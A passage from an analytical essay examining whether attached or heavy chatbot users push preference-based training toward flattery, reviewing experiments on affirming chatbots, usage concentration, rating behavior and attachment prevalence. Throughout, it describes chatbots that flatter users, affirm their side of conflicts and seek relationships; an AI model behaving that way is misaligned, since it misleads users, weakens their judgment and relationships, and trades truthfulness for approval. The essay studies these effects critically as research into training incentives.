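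Some researchers support part of this complaint. *My Boyfriend is AI* set out to destigmatize these relationships rather than treat them as an illness. Banks found that Soulmate's users knew their companions were not real people. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of ChatGPT addiction, arguing that there is too little evidence of harm or impaired functioning. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official clinical diagnosis.

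Impram, Szabo and colleagues make a similar point about the word "attachment" in a recent review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, as reported in Dolan (2026), *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In the strict psychological sense, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws confidence from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Problematic use means losing control, neglecting other priorities or continuing despite real harm. The studies did not establish that people's bonds with machines met either standard. The reviewers describe their selection as non-exhaustive, and the lack of proof does not rule out that some users meet one or both standards.

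Other clinicians think the addiction framework fits. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioral addiction. They suggest it could, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Their article is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, so it is a reason to look for such cases, but not to presume that a devoted user is ill.

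The autonomy argument is strongest against a company that identifies users as dependent and then discounts their ratings. The company would have to judge their mental state from their conversations, and it would sometimes be wrong. Per-user weighting doesn't require that judgment, because it treats heavy users the same whether they use the chatbot for programming or romance.

Discounting a rating in training also differs from forbidding a use. An adult can choose an affectionate chatbot without affecting how it talks to a stranger, but a rating that enters shared training may change the chatbot for both of them, and the stranger has autonomy too. Companies can satisfy many preferences by adjusting the chatbot for each user. Fortune reports that OpenAI's newer models let users pick a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, giving the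 trained model a summary of a user's tastes raised its win rate on personalization from 54.6% to 62.5%, with a loss of one point on following instructions.

A warmth setting, however, can draw only on behavior that the underlying model can still produce. One GPT-4o user complained that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. People who want a companion therefore have a legitimate interest in how the company trains the model they share with everyone else.

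## The view that momentary approval is the fault, whoever gives it

Both arguments so far assume that it matters whose ratings count. That matters much less if most people reward flattery when they have just read it. A company could give every user one vote and still train a chatbot that flatters, because the bias would come from asking people to rate a reply while they are still enjoying being agreed with.

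Early evidence for this view came from the kind of preference data that paid annotators supply. Sharma and colleagues found that such data could favor answers that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful, as Naveed and Fain (2026) recount in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Paid annotators have no relationship with the chatbot to protect, so attachment is unlikely to explain the result. More recent experiments have studied ordinary users.

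### Most people like being told they are right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that treated their actions as justified or one that treated them as unjustified. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had sided against them, and read a single reply.

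In the live chats, people rated the affirming chatbot 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, rated their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, and trusted it more. The imagined conflicts gave the same pattern, with somewhat larger differences. The live-chat difference in quality is about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, then about 59% of the time a random user of the affirming chatbot would give a higher score than a random user of the other chatbot. This preference is modest, but training can amplify it.

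But the comparison chatbot was harsh. Its instructions, which appear in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, were to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have been rejecting condemnation rather than rewarding flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

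In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the affirming one. They were more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

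Anyone who ranked the affirming chatbot first also preferred it to the neutral one, so it would have won at least 54.6% of the votes against the neutral one alone. Each participant had one vote, which makes this a small trial of per-user weighting, and the affirming chatbot still won. The neutral chatbot may have seemed a little cold, though, because a second pass by the model removed any validating language from its replies. Some people may have voted for warmth rather than agreement.

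### More flattery than usual wins no extra approval

If people simply liked flattery, they should like a chatbot better the more it flatters them. Two experiments found that they don't.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 and with the ordinary version at 4.41. Neither sycophantic version's score differed significantly from the ordinary version's. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed differences of up to roughly a quarter of a point. It also could not separate the effect of agreement from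 that of tone, so the accuracy-first version may have lost points for how it disagreed.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that making a chatbot more sycophantic lowered users' approval of it. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, then decided with no chatbot, an ordinary one or a more sycophantic one. On average, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the sycophantic one. Participants found the sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, although the evidence for that was weaker.

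These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. They compared roughly the usual amount of flattery with much less, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with more. Together, the experiments suggest that users' approval rises with a chatbot's agreement up to about the level of current chatbots, then flattens or falls. The subject may also matter, because someone choosing an investment has a reason to want counterarguments that someone describing a quarrel may not have.

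Other research suggests why approval might level off. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated other users' conversations with chatbots associated excitement about the user's views with higher trust, and fawning with lower trust and poorer information. Users may be less sensitive than onlookers to fawning directed at them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants' trust scores averaged 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced their opinions and 4.56 for one that opposed them. One participant distrusted the opposing chatbot because it switched to her opinion as soon as she questioned it.

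Given this pattern, ordinary approval could make a chatbot as flattering as today's and keep it there. It doesn't explain well why a chatbot would keep getting more sycophantic, because most people's ratings would start to reduce the flattery. If attached users want more affirmation than others do, they could still push the model past that point, as people who worry about a small group's influence would predict.

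### Liking a chatbot now and being glad of it later

A rating records how a person feels a few seconds after reading an answer. Someone who enjoyed hearing that a friend was being unreasonable may feel differently after losing that friend. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to apologize or make amends, than people whose chatbot had told them they were wrong. This comparison cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. The researchers also measured people's intentions rather than what happened to the friendships.

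Approval can also change with repetition. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of a chatbot and asked them to talk to it every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user, while the relationship-avoiding versions were formal and impersonal.

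After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the impersonal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the impersonal ones at about the same rate. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, because a person can keep craving something they no longer enjoy much. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting partly by how sad people felt when conversations ended. This sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month as enjoyment faded. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People who had used those versions were also more interested in having an AI companion in the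 future, but their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used the impersonal versions.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23.0% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. That is below the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of an impersonal one, about one more developed this pattern.

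The difference between liking and wanting affects which feedback a company should worry about. Star ratings mostly record liking, so the friendly chatbot's advantage in them would shrink over time. Return visits may reflect wanting, so a company that trained on them could keep rewarding a chatbot that people enjoyed less each week but would miss more.

The trial also gives an unexpected reason to keep some of heavy users' extra weight. The relationship-seeking versions led by 11 points in ratings of the first conversation, but by an average of 7.4 over the whole month. Counting only one early rating per person would therefore have favored first impressions. In a real product, though, people who tire of a chatbot can leave, and the heavy users who remain may be those who never tired of it.

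The appeal of being agreed with doesn't necessarily fade, either. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants consistently rated conversations with an affirming chatbot as more helpful than those with a neutral one, and felt increasingly understood by it. Yet they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. That measure was exploratory, and they spent no less time with other people. If the effect is real, asking users for a second rating three weeks later would not reveal it, because they would still approve of the chatbot.

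Warning people about flattery doesn't remove much of its appeal either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner reduced their wish to use the chatbot again by 0.15 standard deviations. A longer version, which also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being, reduced perceived quality by 0.14, less than half the advantage affirmation had in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. Neither banner reliably changed how right people thought they were. Dan Jurafsky, who worked on both studies, told Stanford University (2026) that users already know models flatter them.

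### What equal votes would leave in place

Suppose that a fraction q of users would choose a flattering answer over a franker one after time to reflect. The aim is then for the ratings to match q. By the earlier covariance formula, the total error under pooled weighting has two parts:

pooled average − q = (p̄ − q) + Cov(v, p) / v̄

The first term is the difference between what the average user rewards in the moment and what users would choose on reflection. The second comes from prolific raters having unusual tastes. Per-user weighting removes the second term but doesn't change the first.

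The table shows how often the ratings would favor the flattering answer if q were 30% and, as in the earlier example, attached users were 2% of all users but gave 45% of the ratings.

| Preference for flattery when rating | Pooled weighting | Per-user weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Attached users 90%, others 55% | 71% | 56% |
| Attached users 90%, others 30% | 57% | 31% |

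If everyone likes flattery equally, equal votes change nothing. If attached users like it more but most other people like it too, equal votes remove 15 of the 41 points of error, and the flattering answer still wins. Equal votes remove nearly all the error only if other users' quick choices already match their considered ones. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, which suggests that, for personal advice, the second case may be closer to the truth than the third. But the 30% is invented, because none of these experiments asked people to judge the same answer again after time to reflect.

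The experiments also provide little evidence on whether attached users like flattery more than other people do. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming chatbot got higher ratings of quality, trust and willingness to return, and that no participant trait, including how much people used AI, reliably changed this advantage. People with positive attitudes toward AI gave higher ratings overall, but their preference for the affirming chatbot was not reliably larger. In an experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that people felt more supported by an affirming chatbot than by a neutral one, and that this difference did not vary between frequent and less frequent AI users.

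These null results are weak evidence that the groups are the same. The 0.46-point difference in quality had a margin of error of about 0.2 points. If the researchers had divided the 800 people into equal halves of light and heavy users, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would have been about 0.4 points. The bonus for affirmation could have been 0.3 points among light users and 0.6 among heavy ones, and the experiment would probably have missed that difference. Cheng and colleagues did not measure attachment to chatbots. If 2% of the population were attached, a sample of 800 would include only about 16 of them.

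A larger experiment could distinguish the cases by showing many attached users and other people the same pairs of answers, one flattering and one frank. Everyone would choose immediately and again a month later, and the company would report how many ratings each person normally gives. If both groups moved away from flattery by similar amounts, the fault would lie in asking too soon. If only attached users had favored flattery at first, and they also gave far more ratings than others, the weighting would be the larger problem. If attached users still preferred the flattering answers after a month, their ratings would be harder to dismiss as a passing impulse. However, the three-week trial suggests that people can keep approving of a chatbot that leaves them less satisfied with the rest of their social life.

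## How unevenly use and ratings are spread

That experiment would need a count of how many ratings each person gives, and no company has published one. Message counts are easier to find and are a reasonable starting point, because people can only rate answers they have received.

### How much use comes from a few people

In autumn 2023, students in three computing courses at Aalto University in Finland could open a GPT-4 chatbot from any page of their course materials. *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom* (Hellas, Leinonen and Leppänen, 2024) reports that 18 of the 214 students studied wrote more than half of the roughly 7,100 messages. Those 18 averaged about 200 messages each, while the other 196 averaged at most 18. The two most active students sent 12% of all messages.

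Part of this unevenness comes from differences between the courses. One taught software engineering with language models, and some of its exercises invited students to use the chatbot. Its students averaged 100 messages each, compared with eight and four in the other two courses. But use was also uneven within courses. In the web development course, where the average was eight, the two most active students sent 156 and 122 messages, and the next most active sent 49.

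Companies publish only partial figures on how unevenly people use the large services. According to OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025), workers at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median employee. Apptopia, a firm that estimates app use, reports in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) that the top tenth of users by time spent averaged 139 minutes a day on ChatGPT in December 2025 and 186 minutes on Claude. Neither source gives these users' share of all messages or time. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, breaks down consumer use by topic, age, country and type of first name, but not by how active people are.

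For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories. The mean was 161.8 conversations per person, but the median was 60. A quarter of the people had 15 or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more.

These figures imply that the most active quarter of people had at least 59% of all the conversations. People in the lowest quarter had at most 15 each, those in the next quarter at most 60, and those in the third at most 193. Together, these three groups account for at most 67 of the average 161.8 conversations per person. Some of the most active people may simply have joined earlier, since the histories cover up to three years.

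Estimating the share of a smaller group requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose the logarithm of each person's use follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The most active users' share of all use is then:

share = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is 1.28 for the top 10% of users and 2.33 for the top 1%. OpenAI's sixfold ratio implies a σ of about 1.09, and the gap between the mean and the median in the donated histories implies a σ of about 1.41.

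| Data | Estimated share of the top 10% | Estimated share of the top 1% | Standard deviation of use ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from ChatGPT at work | 42% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Conversations in donated histories | 55% | 18% | 2.5 |

The last column shows the middle factor in the earlier covariance formula. This factor was about 3 in the invented example. If people rated in proportion to their use, and the correlation between volume and taste were the same weak 0.1, the shift would be 4.5 to 7.5 percentage points with the real figures, instead of the nine in the example.

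These rough estimates probably understate how uneven a consumer chatbot's use is. One covers employees with ChatGPT accounts at work, and the other accepted only active users, so both leave out many people who try a chatbot once or twice. Chai's conversation lengths had no stable average, which suggests that some products have a much longer tail.

### What heavy users do with a chatbot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) provide the most detailed comparison of heavy and light users, based on Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The number of people active on d days roughly followed a power law with an exponential cutoff, which has this form:

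number of users ∝ d^(−α) × e^(−λd)

The first factor produces many occasional users and a long tail of frequent ones. The second makes the tail thin out faster at the far end, which has to happen because nobody can be active on more than 183 days.

The researchers sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more who were active on 50 days or more. The sample contained 11,905 people and nearly 4.9 million messages. The researchers classed people active on 1 to 10 days as low-activity users, 11 to 25 days as middle-activity, and 26 days or more as high-activity. High-activity users therefore make up about half of the sample, though they were a small minority of Copilot's users. This makes the sample good for comparing the groups, but it cannot be used to estimate how many of Copilot's messages the top 1% sent.

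People who used Copilot on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages per conversation. These three differences multiply, so messages must be spread more unevenly across users than active days are. If a company counts each user only once per day, as in a daily return rate, only the difference in active days affects the count.

The table shows some of the subjects people discussed. The last column covers low-activity users in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

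| Share of conversations | Copilot, 1–10 days | Copilot, 26+ days | WildChat, 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Professional writing and editing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

High-activity Copilot users also did more complex tasks and wrote longer sentences. If ratings had been spread the way use was, pooled weighting would have tilted Copilot toward programming and writing and away from small talk, the opposite of what people who worry about attached users expect. A typical high-activity user would still have had at least 1.6 times as many small-talk conversations as a low-activity user, because small talk was a smaller share of their conversations but they were active on at least 2.6 times as many days.

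An average over all heavy users could easily hide a few emotionally attached ones. If one heavy user in 50 talked to Copilot mainly for company, the share of small talk would barely change. Some role-play may also have been counted as creative writing, and most people used Bing Copilot in 2024 to look things up, so it was an unlikely place to find companion users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) does report signs of emotional engagement among some heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

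Other evidence is mixed on how much heavy use is for work. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise in more than 1,500 organizations, found especially intense use among early-career workers. But in the chat histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, only 20.8% of conversations were for work and 19.6% for coursework. More than half were personal in every country, and many of these concerned health, translation or everyday problems. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a study by Fang and colleagues, who collected 48,495 conversations from 82 American adults and found that heavier users had a larger share of reflective exchanges.

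Heavy use at work may also produce fewer ratings than its scale suggests. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* compares companies at the 95th percentile of AI use with typical ones. The leading companies use 3.5 times as much AI per worker, but the number of messages explains only 36% of the gap. Most of the gap comes from richer and more complex use, including long tasks that workers delegate to AI agents. A programmer who delegates an afternoon's work in one message may get only one answer to rate.

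Hicke and Tomlinson also tested whether practice had made heavy users different and found that it mostly had not. People who became heavy users of Copilot already behaved differently from other people in their first conversations, and individuals changed little over six months. The share of conversations in which the user completed a task rose by 0 to 2% over a person's time with Copilot, while the differences between activity groups were roughly ten times as large as the changes within them.

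This weakens the argument that heavy users deserve extra weight because practice has taught them to judge a chatbot. If they are good judges, many of them probably were from the start. A difference in taste between heavy users and other people is also more plausible, since they already differ in how they write and what they ask for. However, the figures for completed tasks are uncertain. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of conversations, and many that the classifier marked as incomplete had no clear task, such as one in which the user only said hello.

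### A public dataset full of power users

Developers outside the largest companies often train on public conversations. WildChat, one of the best-known collections, comes from users who got free access to GPT models in return for permission to publish their chats. They got this access through Hugging Face, a site for developers where few nontechnical people would look for a chatbot.

Hicke and Tomlinson compared the tasks and subjects in WildChat with those in Copilot using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For subjects, WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from Copilot's low-activity users and 0.19 from its high-activity users. For tasks, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat as a whole is therefore closest to Copilot's high-activity users, though it differs noticeably even from them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared WildChat with their donated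 histories and found that it overstated the share of programming by a factor of four to seven.

Weighting each user equally would not correct this bias, because the sample would still be made up of enthusiasts. Even people active in WildChat on ten days or fewer devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming, a larger share than the heaviest Copilot users. The same caution applies to the earlier finding by Jin and colleagues that about a quarter of WildChat messages are renewed attempts with a correction or refinement, because less technical users may correct a chatbot less often or leave.

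WildChat also shows that it can be hard to tell who counts as one user. The dataset has no accounts, so Hicke and Tomlinson identified people by scrambled internet addresses. They removed 3,099 addresses because each had so many conversations, locations or languages that it probably belonged to a shared network. These were 0.2% of all addresses but had 21% of the conversations. Counting each as one person would make what may have been a university or an office look like a single, extraordinarily heavy user. Other WildChat traffic came from programs that sent the same template thousands of times. A company with user accounts can separate people more reliably, but it would also have to exclude automated traffic before measuring how much its heaviest users contribute.

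### Who clicks the rating buttons

In their May 2023 survey, Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked people how often they used ChatGPT and whether they had ever given feedback. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The association was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.166 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Because one of the two questions had only two answers, the square of V gives the share of variation explained, so how often people used ChatGPT explained about 3% of the variation in whether they had ever clicked.

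This weak link doesn't show that daily users rate a larger share of the answers they see, because someone who has read 1,000 answers has had more chances to rate at least one than someone who has read ten. Of those who had used the thumbs, 53.3% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, but the survey did not count their ratings.

The sample was also unrepresentative. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through technical forums, sought people who had given feedback, and warn that their results do not generalize to all ChatGPT users. People who had used AI or data science tools before were more likely to write comments (V = 0.154), which gives some reason to expect that technically minded people are overrepresented in feedback. The survey did not ask about attachment. Among the 78 people who had never given feedback through ChatGPT's interface and explained why, the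 most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

Records of actual behavior give a much lower rate. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Its sample was 372 people who had each made more than ten requests. They had about 6,300 conversations containing 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. That is close to the 1% of replies that Chai users rated with stars.

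Those 200 ratings came from about 120 conversations. Each conversation belongs to one developer, so at most 120 people rated anything, and at least two-thirds of the sample gave no ratings. This isn't strong evidence of a vocal minority, because if the 120 conversations had been spread at random across the 372 people, about 72% of those people would have had none. When ratings are this rare, researchers need to watch the same people for much longer to tell habitual raters from people who happened to click once.

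When ratings are rare, one enthusiast can more easily supply a large share of them. In a pool of 200 ratings, a developer who rated 20 answers would supply 10% of the feedback, even without being an especially heavy user of the assistant. Nam and colleagues don't report how many ratings each person gave, so nobody outside Google can tell whether the sample included someone like this.

One proposed way to get more feedback was to have a language model detect satisfaction or frustration in what developers wrote next. It found a signal in about 8% of turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times as many as had ratings. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. In this tool, a long conversation was often a sign of trouble, whereas Chai's reward model counted continued conversation as success. A heavy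 user's extra feedback could therefore push a model in opposite directions depending on how the chatbot's developer interprets it.

### Ratings in the classroom

The Finnish courses allow a rare comparison of messages and ratings in the same product. After every conversation, students were asked to rate how useful the chatbot had been, from one to five stars. The averages below are calculated from the totals that Hellas and colleagues give for each course.

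| | Course on language models | Other two courses |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used the chatbot | 59 | 159 |
| Messages per student | 100 | 7.5 |
| Ratings per student | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Average rating | 3.8 | 3.1 |

Students in the course on language models sent about 13 times as many messages as the others but gave only about four times as many ratings. They supplied 83% of the messages and 62% of the ratings, probably because the system asked for a rating once per conversation, regardless of length. A company can therefore reduce the influence of heavy users by changing how it asks for ratings, without changing how it weights them.

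If the attached users in the earlier invented example followed this pattern, each would give about seven times as many ratings as an unattached user. That would be too few for the clingy goodnight message to win.

Volume and approval also rose together across the courses. The average of all the ratings was about 3.5 stars. It would have been about 3.3 if every student had counted equally and had given the average rating for their course. The heavier users may have been happier because the chatbot was better at what they asked it to do, rather than because their tastes differed. Some chapters of the web development course covered software so new that the chatbot probably recommended outdated methods, and its median rating in two of those chapters was one star.

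Hellas and colleagues warn that ratings may also be biased because a student who finds the chatbot useless may leave after one low rating, while a satisfied "superuser" could give hundreds of high ones. The three courses produced only 733 ratings in total, so few students could have done that here, but a commercial chatbot has no such limit.

### Many people speaking once

Feedback sometimes comes mostly from many people who each contribute a little. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They conclude that prolific posters did not drive most of the activity. The average was 1.53 posts per person, and the median was one. Five posts put someone in the top 2%, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times. Around half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time.

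The fifth of these people who posted most often wrote at most 48% of the posts, because each of the others wrote at least one. By the same rough method as before, the top fifth of users would account for about 60% of messages in ChatGPT at work and 71% of conversations in the donated histories. However, posting in public takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Dai and colleagues counted only posts, not comments or votes. They also excluded very short posts and those with fewer than two comments.

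The comparison changes if it includes people who never posted. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, and nearly all of them never posted on the forum. People who rate answers may be as unusual a group as those who post, even if each gives only a few ratings.

Emotional posts also came from many people, most of whom posted only once. Dai and colleagues found 2,926 posts about attachment or companionship from 2,665 people, and 2,253 about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support from 2,052 people. Both groups averaged 1.1 posts per person, so a few devoted users could not have written most of the posts.

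People with an emotional stake in the chatbot were prominent among those who complained after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In the week after the launch, 1,332 posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, dissatisfaction at losing GPT-4o, or distress about missing conversations. At least 406 of them, or 30%, involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. Dai and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI research that found that only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues.

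The two percentages measure different things, and people are more likely to post about a loss than about an ordinary day. Still, an uncommon kind of use can account for a large share of the feedback even if no single user gives much. If the same happened with ratings, capping each user's contribution would do little to correct the imbalance, and a company would have to ask a random sample of users for ratings or give more weight to ratings from the kinds of people who seldom respond.

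### Counting ratings per person

Uneven use is well documented, and much of the heaviest use involves programming, writing or other work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, comes closer than most sources to showing how ratings are spread among users. It lists monthly totals of thumbs ratings and the percentage that were positive, and notes that the people who give them are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from typical ones. The totals don't show how many people gave the ratings, so 10,000 ratings in a month could come from 10,000 people or from 100.

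Outside researchers could start counting users' ratings without a company's help. People in Europe have a legal right to a copy of their ChatGPT data, which includes a list of the answers they have rated. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected such files from 300 users and surveyed them about how often they used chatbots and why, though users could choose not to donate their list of ratings. Adding questions about attachment would allow a direct test of whether attached users rate more often per message than others do. The argument that attached users can steer the model is missing this comparison.

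Donated files would measure typical habits better than extreme ones. A random sample of 300 users would include only about three from the top 1% of raters, and people who confide in a chatbot may be the least willing to share their histories. A company with intact user IDs could avoid both problems by publishing the share of ratings that came from its top 1% and 10% of raters, and those people's share of messages.

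## What attached users ask for and reward

A count of ratings per person would show how much the most prolific raters contribute, but not whether they are attached to the chatbot. To learn that, a company would also have to identify its attached users. Published attempts to do this use different definitions of attachment, and some count people while others count messages or conversations.

### How many users are attached

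OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users and messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. For Claude, Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, and *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million from December. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the newest of these, counts people who ask what they should do in their own lives, a much broader group than attached users.

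| What researchers counted | Share of users | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened attachment, ChatGPT, October 2025 | 0.15% in a given week | 0.03% of messages |
| Companionship or role-play, Claude, April 2025 | No figure | Under 0.5% of conversations |
| Moderate or severe attachment, Claude, December 2025 | No figure | About 0.3% of conversations |
| Requests for personal guidance, Claude, March and April 2026 | About 6%, judged by one conversation each | No figure |

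ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI defines heightened attachment narrowly, as exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. That would leave out someone who considers ChatGPT a friend but also has a full social life. OpenAI's earlier research found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional issues, which is more than 60 times the share of messages that showed signs of heightened attachment.

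The estimate is also uncertain because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be mistakes. The system could also miss many attached people who don't mention their feelings. OpenAI warns that the figures may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI's published figures don't establish what share of all messages attached users send, because the 0.03% covers only messages that show signs of attachment. If attached users write as many messages as other users, they send 0.15% of all messages, and one in five of those shows signs of attachment. If they write 20 times as many, they send about 2.9% of all messages, and about one in 100 of those shows signs.

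Anthropic's 2025 study had a similar gap. It did not analyze individual users, so it could not estimate how many were attached. It classified 2.9% of conversations as affective, meaning that people came for emotional or psychological reasons. In most of these conversations, people wanted coaching or advice about relationships. Romantic and sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of all conversations, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it.

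Anthropic checked whether a few people had supplied most of the affective conversations. Its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. Anthropic concludes that heavy users did not drive its results, while noting that such users may exist. But heavy users can easily go unnoticed in a random sample of conversations. Suppose Anthropic sampled 1% of all conversations, and a group of people each had 30 affective conversations in those two weeks. Most of the group would not appear in the sample, and those who did would appear an average of 1.15 times.

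Repeat users were more visible in the 2026 sample. Anthropic began with a million conversations, and keeping only one per user left about 639,000.

### What attached users ask for

In the Claude conversations that showed moderate or severe attachment, people most often used the model as a substitute therapist. Many others treated it as a romantic partner. *Who's in Charge?* describes one group of severe cases in which people named their AI partner, marked anniversaries and wrote "memory files" to preserve its identity between conversations. In over half of these cases, people described the relationship as real rather than role-play. Most attached users bonded with the AI system itself rather than with a character they created.

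People who depended on Claude to function asked for instructions more than affection. Some asked for direction on almost every action, such as whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed, but most of the rest came from people with at least some support. A language model wrote these descriptions from groups of conversations, so they are better evidence of what people wanted than of how common each request was.

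They also describe requests rather than ratings. An attached user might reward an affectionate reply, but might just as easily click thumbs-down whenever the chatbot forgets a name and rate nothing else.

People who lack support may have good reasons to value agreement. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's views on using chatbots for personal advice, participants who liked an agreeable chatbot often had no comparable human support. One transgender participant turned to chatbots because looking for affirmation elsewhere could be disheartening and sometimes exposed them to transphobia within the LGBTQ community. Other participants called chatbots "pandering" or worried that chatbots would never question harmful behavior.

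Similarly, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users valued ChatGPT as an accessible therapeutic resource. Others found its praise meaningless because it would validate any position, and some lost motivation when they realized it had flattered their work. Neither study separated attached users from everyone else, but both suggest that people who seek emotional support may not all want the same thing.

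Disagreement among attached users would weaken their influence. In the earlier goodnight example, they supplied 45% of the ratings and favored the clingy reply 90% of the time. If they had favored it only 60% of the time, its overall share would have been about 49%, and it would have lost.

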